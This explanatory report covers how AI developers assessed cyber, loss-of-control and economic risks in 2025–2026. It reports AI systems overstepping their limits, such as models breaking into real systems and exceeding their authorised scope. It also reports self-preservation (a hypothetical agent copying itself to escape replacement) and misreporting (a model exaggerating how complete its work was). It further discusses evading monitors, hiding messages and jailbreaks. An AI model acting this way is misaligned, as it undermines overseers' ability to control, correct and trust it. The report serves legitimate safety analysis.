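RAND measured uplift directly in a study of people using chatbots from August 2025. Participants had eight hours to attempt cybersecurity challenges, and the researchers found no statistically significant uplift. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that they later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, with prompts that contained almost no security knowledge.

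The second test had no human comparison group, but its result is still convincing for these challenges. If the agent finishes the job with almost no help from the operator, then almost all of a novice's success comes from the agent. The result also shows how quickly an uplift study can go out of date, in this case because agents replaced chatbots.

"Uplift" can mean a model's improvement over earlier models or how much better an attacker does with a model than without it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) used the first meaning when it described AISI's April result for Mythos Preview as "a meaningful uplift in overall capability". OpenAI's capability tests for Astra didn't measure the second directly. The model worked alone, so the company had to infer how much it would help people. That inference is reasonable for an unskilled attacker and a model that needs little guidance, but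 weaker for a state agency that could already do much of the same work.

Even a good measure of uplift would not predict how much harm a model will cause. Harm also depends on how many people want to carry out attacks, how well they choose their targets, and on defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out this benefit. They recommend testing models against active defenders, although such tests are expensive and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

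The capabilities of other available models also matter. In July 2026 AISI found that the best models with freely downloadable weights performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Price is not much of an obstacle. AISI estimated that a full run on its simulated network costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with the open model GLM-5.2.

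If the gap stays this small, restricting a model delays attackers by perhaps half a year and gives defenders that time to prepare. The delay could be longer for the newest abilities, because AISI does not know whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. Kimi K3, the only model in the table that anyone can download, is an early sign that they might. It completed the 32 steps once, and Moonshot later released its weights.

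### Testing the safeguards

Capability tests such as AISI's run with the developer's cyber classifiers switched off, so the developer has to show separately that its safeguards would stop attackers from using the model's abilities.

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers that can block its answers, and reviews or bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests using jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules).

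That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and the calculation leaves out every other layer of defence, but it shows why a developer cannot rely on refusals alone.

OpenAI also paid four private organisations to look for jailbreaks, and let them see which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The company's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploiting software flaws, and it added protections against them. It expects that some jailbreaks will always exist, so it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

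Refusals also hinder defenders, who often need to prove that a flaw is exploitable before they can decide how urgently to fix it. OpenAI gives vetted defenders more permissive access through a programme called Daybreak Blue, which raises Astra's completion rate on such tasks from 2.4 per cent to 92 per cent. A trusted account would therefore be valuable to a thief, and OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

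### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it was sure they were necessary. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet the stricter rules. By 18 August, OpenAI had "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It rated Astra Critical on 1 September.

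This follows OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, under which the company sometimes treats a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out. The practice is sensible when tests show only the minimum a model can do. If OpenAI had been wrong about Astra in August, it would have lost a few weeks of work, while waiting for proof could have left a very capable model running under weak controls.

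The most persuasive evidence for the final rating came from tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and watched it work without hints. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. When they asked Astra to try the official release, it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

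Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more limited capabilities. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none in the hardest group. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. These results may be compatible with OpenAI's, because the targets differed and OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular tested it without public internet access. Still, the Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's account of its expert tests describes two. The rating seems to depend partly on a cautious judgement about how far those successes would generalise.

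OpenAI decided that Astra's protections were sufficient for release after the usual recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group, which drew on an internal safeguards report. It made Astra broadly available but initially kept the model's advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue access to follow. OpenAI accepted that this would inconvenience legitimate users, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported its warning that the safeguards might interrupt harmless work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI has released only a summary of the safeguards report because the full version contains details that could help attackers. Outsiders can therefore examine much of the evidence about Astra's abilities but must rely more on OpenAI's word that its protections are good enough.

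## How do developers assess loss of control?

Evaluators can show that a model can hack by having it retrieve hidden text. No comparable test shows that people will stay in control of a model, so developers have to argue that they will. They use evidence that the model can't cause a loss of control, that it isn't inclined to, or that safeguards would stop it if it tried.

The network agent in the first section copied itself to a spare server before its engineers could replace it. Before installing it, the company might have found that the agent couldn't get a copy of itself running without help, that it never tried to in thousands of realistic trials, or that copying would set off an alarm in time for an engineer to delete the copy.

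Evidence that a model cannot cause a loss of control is the most reassuring kind, because it holds whatever the model's aims are. But it no longer applies when the developer builds a more capable model. Once an agent can run a server, for example, the company has to rely on the agent's good behaviour and on monitoring, and it is harder to be sure of either. A model that behaves well in tests may have recognised that it was being tested, and monitoring covers only the systems connected to it.

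Anthropic's risk reports show this shift well, because the company has made the same kind of argument for one model after another since October 2025.

### The October 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model would act on its own in misaligned ways and contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

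Anthropic (2025) focused on models used inside the company or a major government. For each route to catastrophe, it stated how much of its reassurance came from Claude Opus 4's general abilities, the model's goals and tendencies, the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour, or something specific to that route.

The evidence was strong against schemes that would need long, reliable work without detection, and weaker against harm from a single act. As a rough illustration, if monitoring had a one-in-five chance of catching each harmful act, independently of the others, a scheme that takes 20 acts would go unnoticed about 1 per cent of the time (0.8^20), while a single act would go unnoticed 80 per cent of the time.

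### The February 2026 report

The first Risk Report under Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic was concerned with sabotage that makes a future catastrophe more likely, for example by increasing the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50 per cent. A rise from 2 to 3 per cent would be an increase of that size.

Anthropic examined eight pathways. A model could hold back effort across safety research or undermine particular projects. It could plant weaknesses in code or tamper with training data to help later models. It could copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. It could also sabotage research at another AI developer or decisions within a major government.

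Only the two pathways about copying and unauthorised running involve people losing control of the model itself. In the others, engineers could still switch the model off, but it would already have damaged research, code or decisions. Anthropic's category is therefore broader than the everyday meaning of loss of control, although sabotaged safety research could make later models harder to control.

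The likelihood of sabotage depends heavily on how people use a model. Anthropic would consider sabotage very unlikely if models were unreliable at complex technical tasks and people always reviewed their work closely, and highly plausible if models routinely did major technical work with as little supervision as a senior engineer gets. Opus 4.6 fell between these cases. It could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, though not with full reliability, and Anthropic used it both with and without a human operator.

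The company supported its assessment with four claims, which follow those in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model:

1. There was little reason to expect dangerous goals. Earlier models gave no sign of them, Anthropic's training did not seem to encourage them, and researchers who deliberately tried to train coherently or subtly misaligned models found it difficult.
2. Tests of the model's behaviour found no "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that it pursued consistently across many situations. They did find limited misalignment in particular contexts.
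3. The model could not have undermined those tests. Anthropic's evidence included its limited reliability on complex tasks, measurements of its ability to sabotage work and hide messages, and exercises with deliberately misaligned models.
4. The model had limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, and limited ability to complete long software projects.

The first two claims concern the model's propensities, and the last two concern what it is unable to do. The second claim depends on the third, because a clean result on a behaviour test is much weaker evidence if the model can fake it. Monitoring and security controls provided further protection.

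Anthropic rated the sabotage risk "very low but not negligible" and the risk from automated AI research "very low". Its highest rating in February was low risk with substantial uncertainty, for novel chemical and biological weapons.

### A better-behaved model with a higher risk

In April Anthropic reassessed the risk for a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though it describes the model as apparently the best-aligned the company had released. The risk was higher because Mythos Preview was much better at software and hacking than Opus 4.6 and people used it with less supervision, so any harmful attempt was more likely to succeed.

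Anthropic reasoned that a model can cause harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the action succeeds. The company assessed the likelihood of an attempt from evidence about alignment, and the likelihood of success from evidence about monitoring and security. It acknowledged that its Mythos Preview model had the opportunity to perform most of the actions in the risk pathways the company examined, and that limited access alone could not rule out any of them.

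Evidence from earlier models was also less informative about Mythos Preview, because the step up from Opus 4.6 was larger than the steps between previous releases. Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4.6 or its predecessors had been pursuing dangerous goals, some sign would have appeared during heavy use. But a sufficiently capable model might do nothing suspicious for months to avoid being caught. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6, because it would have expected some less successful attempts at concealment first.

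The company looked for signs of misalignment in the model's behaviour and for its causes in training. Training might reward bad conduct directly, or reward a minor fault that the model generalises into something worse. Both should leave traces in the training data or task design. Other causes are harder to detect. A bad habit from initial training could survive later correction, many harmless-looking examples could together teach a harmful tendency, or a model could produce innocent-looking work while concealing its aims.

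Anthropic checked its training tasks for ways to cheat and for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. No task scored highly for power-seeking. The company found and fixed many other faults, but didn't catch some problematic tasks until after training had begun. It also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors posed a significant risk with Mythos Preview, but said the same standard of rigour would be inadequate for more capable models.

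Anthropic also narrowed the threat model. In February, it had included innocent mistakes in very high-stakes situations, but in April it excluded "honest mistakes" while still counting misaligned actions whose harm was a side effect. This makes the category more coherent, but a lower rating does not measure the risk that a well-meaning model accidentally breaks something important.

### The August 2026 decomposition

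By August, Anthropic had turned its argument into a formal breakdown of risk, which focused on Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model, Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not intend to release Model 2.

The breakdown uses an unusual definition of misalignment, treating it as a property of a particular computation inside a model, such as a step in working out an answer. A computation is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model. It counts as misaligned even if the output looks harmless and nobody could observe the problem.

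Risk is the total catastrophic harm that Anthropic expects from such computations after its safeguards have had their effect. With R for risk, the breakdown is:

R = R_covered + R_other + R_engineered

R_covered = R_known + R_pervasive + R_context

R_covered is the risk of harm through one of the eight pathways from natural misalignment, which is misalignment that no person or AI system caused on purpose. R_other is the risk from natural misalignment through any other pathway. R_engineered is the risk from misalignment that a person or another AI system deliberately introduced.

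The covered risk has three parts:

- **Known misalignment** (R_known) is a kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Its probability is high, because the company has seen examples. Anthropic expects little catastrophic harm from it, since the models seemed to be trying to complete their tasks.
- **Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment** (R_pervasive) would appear across a wide range of situations and could contribute to one of the eight pathways. Anthropic considers it very unlikely, because training or testing should have revealed it.
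- **Unknown, severe and context-dependent misalignment** (R_context) would appear only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. Anthropic expects low harm from it, but with less confidence.

Each part is then the product of three factors:

R_i = p_i × h_i × u_i

Here p is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, h is the expected harm if it occurs and nothing prevents its effects, and u is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Roughly, evidence about propensity lowers p, evidence of inability lowers h, and evidence about safeguards lowers u.

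Anthropic rates the factors in words, so the numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works. They use a scale on which a global catastrophe that is certain to happen scores 100.

| Form of misalignment | p | h | u | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | 0.001 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
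| Total covered risk | | | | 0.05 |

A total of 0.05 represents the same expected harm as a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe. Most of that total comes from misalignment that nobody has seen, although only the known misalignment is certain to exist.

### How much depends on secrecy

In its August argument, Anthropic first claims that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", the abilities they would need to undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. This claim does not appear in the formula. Not finding misalignment is good evidence that it is rare if the models can't hide it well, but much weaker evidence if they can.

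If this claim were false in the invented example, Anthropic would have to take unknown misalignment more seriously and expect its safeguards to catch less of it. If p for the pervasive kind rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and u from 0.4 to 0.8, that risk becomes 0.4. If p for the context-dependent kind rises to 0.2 and u to 0.5, that risk becomes 0.1. The total becomes 0.51, about ten times the original, because one mistaken assumption has changed four of the factors at once.

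Developers' assessments therefore still rely heavily on inability, but now on a model's inability to act secretly. In February, Anthropic could also argue that Opus 4.6 was too unreliable for many long projects. That argument was always going to weaken, because developers want models to become good at long projects. Nobody needs a commercial model to be good at deceiving its monitors, so developers have some hope that the inability to act secretly will last longer.

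Google's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness covers much the same abilities. If a model can't work out its circumstances or get around basic oversight, developers can treat its good behaviour in a test as largely genuine.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reviewed each claim in the August argument and thought the one about covert capabilities was probably true for now. Anthropic acknowledged that it might be wrong about these capabilities, and that several of its other claims would fail if it were. Much of the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise.

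thezvi accepts the formula but points out that it is true by definition. Any risk can be split into known and unknown parts and then into probability, harm and the share left unmitigated, so the hard part is finding values for them. A developer still gains something from writing the formula out. It shows that a very low p for pervasive misalignment has to do a lot of work, because safeguards would probably perform poorly against a problem that had already escaped every test. On this point Anthropic is cautious too, and claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.

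For known and context-dependent misalignment, the case for low u resembles the reasoning in the 2025 pilot. A model trying to cause a catastrophe would probably need many attempts. Many of these would happen where Anthropic has monitoring, so staff would notice at least one and respond. This argument is reasonable for a long scheme, as the earlier calculation showed. But the attempts are not independent if the model learns which systems have no monitoring and uses only those.

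thezvi also doubts that the eight pathways are enough. If a developer lists eight dangers and prepares for each, its success against them is weak evidence about a ninth that it never considered. The unlisted danger may not even require hostile intent, since an agent can corrupt a training system as a side effect of pursuing something else. Anthropic accounts for unlisted pathways through R_other and rates that risk low, but it has little to go on beyond its own effort to think of everything.

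### From "very low" to "low"

The misalignment rating stayed at some version of "very low" for most of a year. In June, Anthropic described the risk from Mythos 5 as "low" in the summary of its system card, but corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the detailed assessment. The August change to the rating, unlike the June wording, was deliberate.

| Report | Main model | Rating of misalignment risk |
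|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |

Anthropic chose "low" out of caution, though it judged that the claims about covered risk still supported "very low". It said it was more uncertain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It had not found a model with a dangerous long-term goal.

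Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's own incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that evaluators could measure their abilities, and a configuration error in a contractor's test environment had left them connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during one of its tests, for which the evaluators had deliberately given the model internet access.

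These incidents show that a model may go beyond its permitted targets while pursuing an assigned task, which matters for the formula's estimate of harm from known misalignment. They also raise doubts about u, another factor in the formula. thezvi objects that Anthropic's argument relies on noticing bad behaviour, yet the company did not notice the three break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old test records.

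That objection is strong, though it applies more to which systems Anthropic monitored than to how well its monitors work. The break-ins began in an outside company's test environment, and good monitoring of Anthropic's own systems would not necessarily have caught them. But the estimate of u should include both gaps in coverage and missed alarms, because a safeguard can't prevent incidents in systems it doesn't cover.

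The new rating arguably had a second reason. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts. As thezvi notes, the overall rating therefore couldn't have been "very low", whatever had happened in the cyber tests.

Anthropic still rated the risk as low when it released its next model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, confirms that the model meets the misalignment threat model's conditions on reliance, access and subterfuge, as some earlier models did. Anthropic can no longer say that any of these models falls short of the threshold, so the low rating depends on the models' inclinations and on Anthropic's safeguards.

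Mythos 5.1 was somewhat better at acting covertly than its predecessors. It was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks without being detected. Anthropic treated these results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, but concluded that they did not raise the overall risk above the August level.

During internal use, monitors detected the model getting around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions they checked. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish users' tasks and had no separate goal, and found no overtly malicious acts or long-running deception. Even 0.01 per cent of a million completions is 100, so what the model does in those cases matters more than how rare they are. Finding no long-running deception also becomes less informative as models get better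 at acting covertly.

### Automated AI research and the tests that ran out

Anthropic's rating for automated AI research also rose, from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The company was less confident in this assessment than before because models had saturated its most concrete tests and it saw early signs that progress might be speeding up.

A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them or measure further improvement. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated research tasks. Anthropic therefore did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1, and now gives them little weight when deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold.

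Anthropic now relies most on the experience of its own staff, who used Mythos 5.1 extensively before release. They found that it often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, left important claims unverified and ignored key instructions. The model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers, especially the more senior ones. This evidence is relevant because the threshold is about replacing those staff, but it is hard for outsiders to check.

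Anthropic has also built a new test, CoBench. A model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and must find the cause of a technical problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. According to thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. In a later run on a slightly larger set of problems, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Claude Opus 5.

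Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 per cent on CoBench, and perhaps much more. A score of 60 per cent is therefore evidence that a model has not reached that threshold. A score of 90 per cent would not prove that it had, because CoBench tests whether a model can diagnose a known fault, and research also requires choosing questions worth studying.

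The other half of the threshold is a doubling in the speed of AI progress caused by automation. Anthropic tracks this partly with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one number. Mythos 5 scored 159.5, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0. The uncertainty around each score is several points wide, so these differences are too small to show much.

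All three models are above the trend that held before Mythos Preview. Anthropic interprets this as a single jump that raised the trend line, after which progress continued at its old pace. That fits the recent scores, but it is hard to tell from a few months of results whether this was one jump or the start of a steeper climb. The company also has internal measures of research speed, many of which it removed from the public report as too sensitive. It concluded that AI tools had been a key factor in keeping progress at its current rate, but found no clear signs of a dramatic acceleration. It conceded that its indicators lag, so a very recent change would be hard to detect.

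(Outside reviewers have examined parts of these assessments. METR (2026), for example, reviewed the section on automated research in the February report and expected Anthropic to update the public version.)

### OpenAI's layers of protection

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the same three kinds of evidence when the company has to show that a misaligned model can't cause severe harm. The company's practice in 2026 suggests that the mix of evidence changes over a model's life.

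A model's behaviour changes during training, so an alignment test from last week may not describe the current model. This helps explain why OpenAI relies on sandboxes and monitoring then, and more on the model's own alignment later. The order makes sense, but it means that evidence about the model's propensities matters most when a failure could do the most damage.

OpenAI strengthened the earlier layers after one of its unreleased models reached external systems during internal cyber testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it improved its safeguards.

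The safety documentation OpenAI proposed in September would make this kind of preparation routine before major training runs. A safety case for a training run is harder to write than one for a release because the model does not exist yet. Evaluators can test the version that enters training, but they have to predict what training will produce. A convincing case would therefore have to rest mostly on safeguards strong enough to work even if the model turns out more capable than expected.

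Evidence about propensity can also stop a release. In late September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month despite rating it Critical for cybersecurity, because it judged its safeguards sufficient. Many of those safeguards, such as refusals and account checks, are meant to stop customers from misusing the model. They protect much less against a model that exceeds a harmless request. No threshold in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework specifies how reliably a model must stay within its authorised scope, so outsiders can't tell from the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra what result a future model would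 need for release.

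## How do developers assess job losses and other economic risks?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model strayed outside its authorised scope, but none of the main safety frameworks provides for shelving a model because of its effect on jobs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) and Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026), Google's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026) set no threshold for unemployment, wages or hiring. Developers instead deal with these effects in usage data, tests of office work, surveys, policy papers and essays by their executives.

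In its framework, OpenAI counts hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage as severe harm, but it considers only damage from the abilities it tracks, such as hacking. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closer to covering job losses, since it depends on whether a model could replace the company's whole research staff. But Anthropic's concern is that automated research could advance faster than humans can oversee it. The ability to replace every accountant in the country would not by itself cross any of its thresholds.

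### What people use AI for

Anthropic assesses economic risks mainly through its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts. The questions covered the skills of the user and the model, the complexity of the task, how much autonomy Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal.

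Anthropic last updated the Index on 26 June 2026. Earlier editions used seven-day samples, but for the June edition Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day and recorded what each one produced. It found large differences in how much people delegate. A typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges in Anthropic's chat products, while the typical session that did so in Claude Code, its programming agent, contained a single human prompt.

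People stayed more involved in better-paid work. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much computing (measured in tokens) as those from the worst-paid third, and users took about one and a half times as many turns. Anthropic thinks this looks more like AI adding to people's work than replacing it. But a law firm may still need fewer lawyers even if its lawyers are heavily involved when they use Claude to improve contracts.

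The Index also covers only Claude, and Anthropic matches each conversation to an occupation by its task. If a shop owner asks Claude to draft a lease, the conversation counts as legal work whether or not a lawyer would otherwise have drafted it.

Anthropic launched a survey in April 2026 to learn more about its users, and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to samples of their sessions. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Only 10 per cent thought they were likely to lose their own job in that time, and 38 per cent of those, or about 4 per cent of all respondents, gave AI as a reason. Respondents worried more about junior colleagues than about themselves.

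People who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. This may partly reflect who answered the survey. About 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which account for only 4 per cent of US jobs, and 12 per cent of respondents were women. The survey would also miss anyone who lost a job to AI and stopped using Claude.

### From usage to exposure

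An occupation is "exposed" to AI if AI can do, or already does, a large share of its tasks. Older measures relied on judgements about what a language model could do in theory. A task scored 1 if a model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need additional tools to do so, and 0 otherwise.

In March 2026 Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory combined these scores with data on Claude usage to create a measure called "observed exposure", which gives more weight to fully automated use than to assistance. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption potential* reports that models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of computer and mathematical tasks, while Claude usage covered 33 per cent. A model could speed up sending a prescription to a pharmacy, for example, but Anthropic had never observed Claude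 doing it. Programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75 per cent.

Massenkoff and McCrory then compared exposure with US employment data. They found no statistically significant rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations. According to City AM's *Anthropic: AI hasn't caused job losses yet, but hiring is slowing*, they also found that people aged 22 to 25 were starting new jobs in those occupations at a rate about 14 per cent lower than in 2022, though this result was only marginally significant.

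Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) describes the measure as an early-warning system for white-collar job losses. Anthropic notes that, years later, economists still disagree about how many jobs industrial robots and Chinese imports destroyed. Choosing a method before any large effect appears is sensible because it leaves researchers less room to pick the one that gives the answer they expect. However, researchers can use exposure only to decide which occupations to watch, since a highly exposed occupation could shrink, or could grow because its services have become cheaper.

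### Testing models on office work

*Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, OpenAI's best-known economic assessment. It tests models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of more than 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and based them on real work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan.

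OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than its predecessor did, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

The research firm SemiAnalysis objects that each task in the original GDPval supplies every detail the model needs, whereas finding those details is a large part of most jobs. Its own test, GDPx, gives models up to eight hours in a simulated workplace. One assignment involves searching about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed 12 per cent of the work overall, and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. A model can therefore improve steadily on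 well-specified tasks and still be a poor replacement for workers who usually have to define the task themselves.

Even a perfect test of ability would leave out the other half of the employment question. Suppose that a service used to take h hours of human work each time, that AI now does a share a of it, and that customers buy the service Q times a year. The human work that remains is:

L = h × (1 − a) × Q

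If AI does 90 per cent of the work, customers must buy ten times as much for employment to stay level. At 99 per cent, they must buy a hundred times as much. A test like GDPval helps to estimate the share of work AI can do, but it doesn't measure how much customers will buy, which depends on prices and on what people want. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's output, which can be considerable.

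### What employers report

Anthropic has studied its own staff, who may be among the heaviest users of AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August its AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that since early 2025, junior employees have fallen from 21 to 14 per cent of Anthropic's technical staff, and from 27 to 9 per cent of its technical hires. In Anthropic's April survey of its managers, about one in three in machine learning and one in five in software engineering said AI had led them to cut back on hiring.

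These percentages come from a company that tripled in size in a year. If a technical department grew from 1,000 people to 3,000 while its junior share fell from 21 to 14 per cent, the number of juniors would have doubled, from 210 to 420. In a department that stayed the same size, the same fall in share would mean losing a third of junior posts. Anthropic's experience may therefore be a better guide to which skills employers will want than to how many people they will employ.

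For *Working with AI* (2026), published on 23 November, Anthropic's researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 American businesses that use Claude. Qubit's Hungarian account, *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026; "They don't fire, they just don't hire"), reports that only two businesses had abolished a role and put someone out of work. Two thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, mostly by leaving new posts unfilled. Nine had cut contractors, and one financial company had dropped well over a hundred, all abroad.

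The sample was not random, and nobody can observe how many people a company would have hired without AI. But the pattern explains why job losses could be hard to see in official figures. A company that never creates a post has no redundancy to report, and American unemployment figures do not include a programmer in another country who loses a contract.

### Independent evidence from 2026

The strongest sign of harm outside the companies concerns the same age group. In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement across the whole workforce.

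Economists dispute how much of the gap AI caused. People use AI most in software, but software companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, so they might have cut junior jobs anyway. Managers told Anthropic that AI had reduced their hiring, which is some evidence that AI contributed, though they may prefer to credit new technology rather than admit that they hired too many people in 2021.

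Wu, by contrast, found no spike in graduate unemployment. Both findings can be true, because a graduate who wanted to work in an exposed occupation such as programming but now works in a shop is not unemployed. Unemployment is therefore a poor measure of this kind of harm, and a large gap in one group of occupations does not reliably indicate how many people are out of work.

AI may also affect pay before it affects employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok of the investment company Apollo used data from Anthropic's Economic Index to compare 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. After 2023, real wage growth in the occupations more exposed to AI fell by 6.7 per cent relative to the others, but they detected no effect on employment. The fall was 24.3 per cent for service workers, while top earners saw no significant change. Edlich and Slok estimated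 the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

The method can attribute the change to AI only if the two groups of occupations would otherwise have followed the same trend. That is a strong assumption for low-paid service work, where labour shortages after the pandemic had pushed wages up unusually fast. The result is still a good reason to track pay as well as jobs.

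### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats economic disruption as one of the main dangers of AI. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines that a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appears. He lists five things to worry about: the country's own intentions ("autonomy risks"), people who use it to cause destruction, people who use it to seize power, economic disruption, and indirect effects of rapid change.

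Amodei lists economic disruption alongside autonomy and misuse. But he describes the first three dangers on his list as security risks, and discusses the economy assuming they have been dealt with. He repeats his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years.

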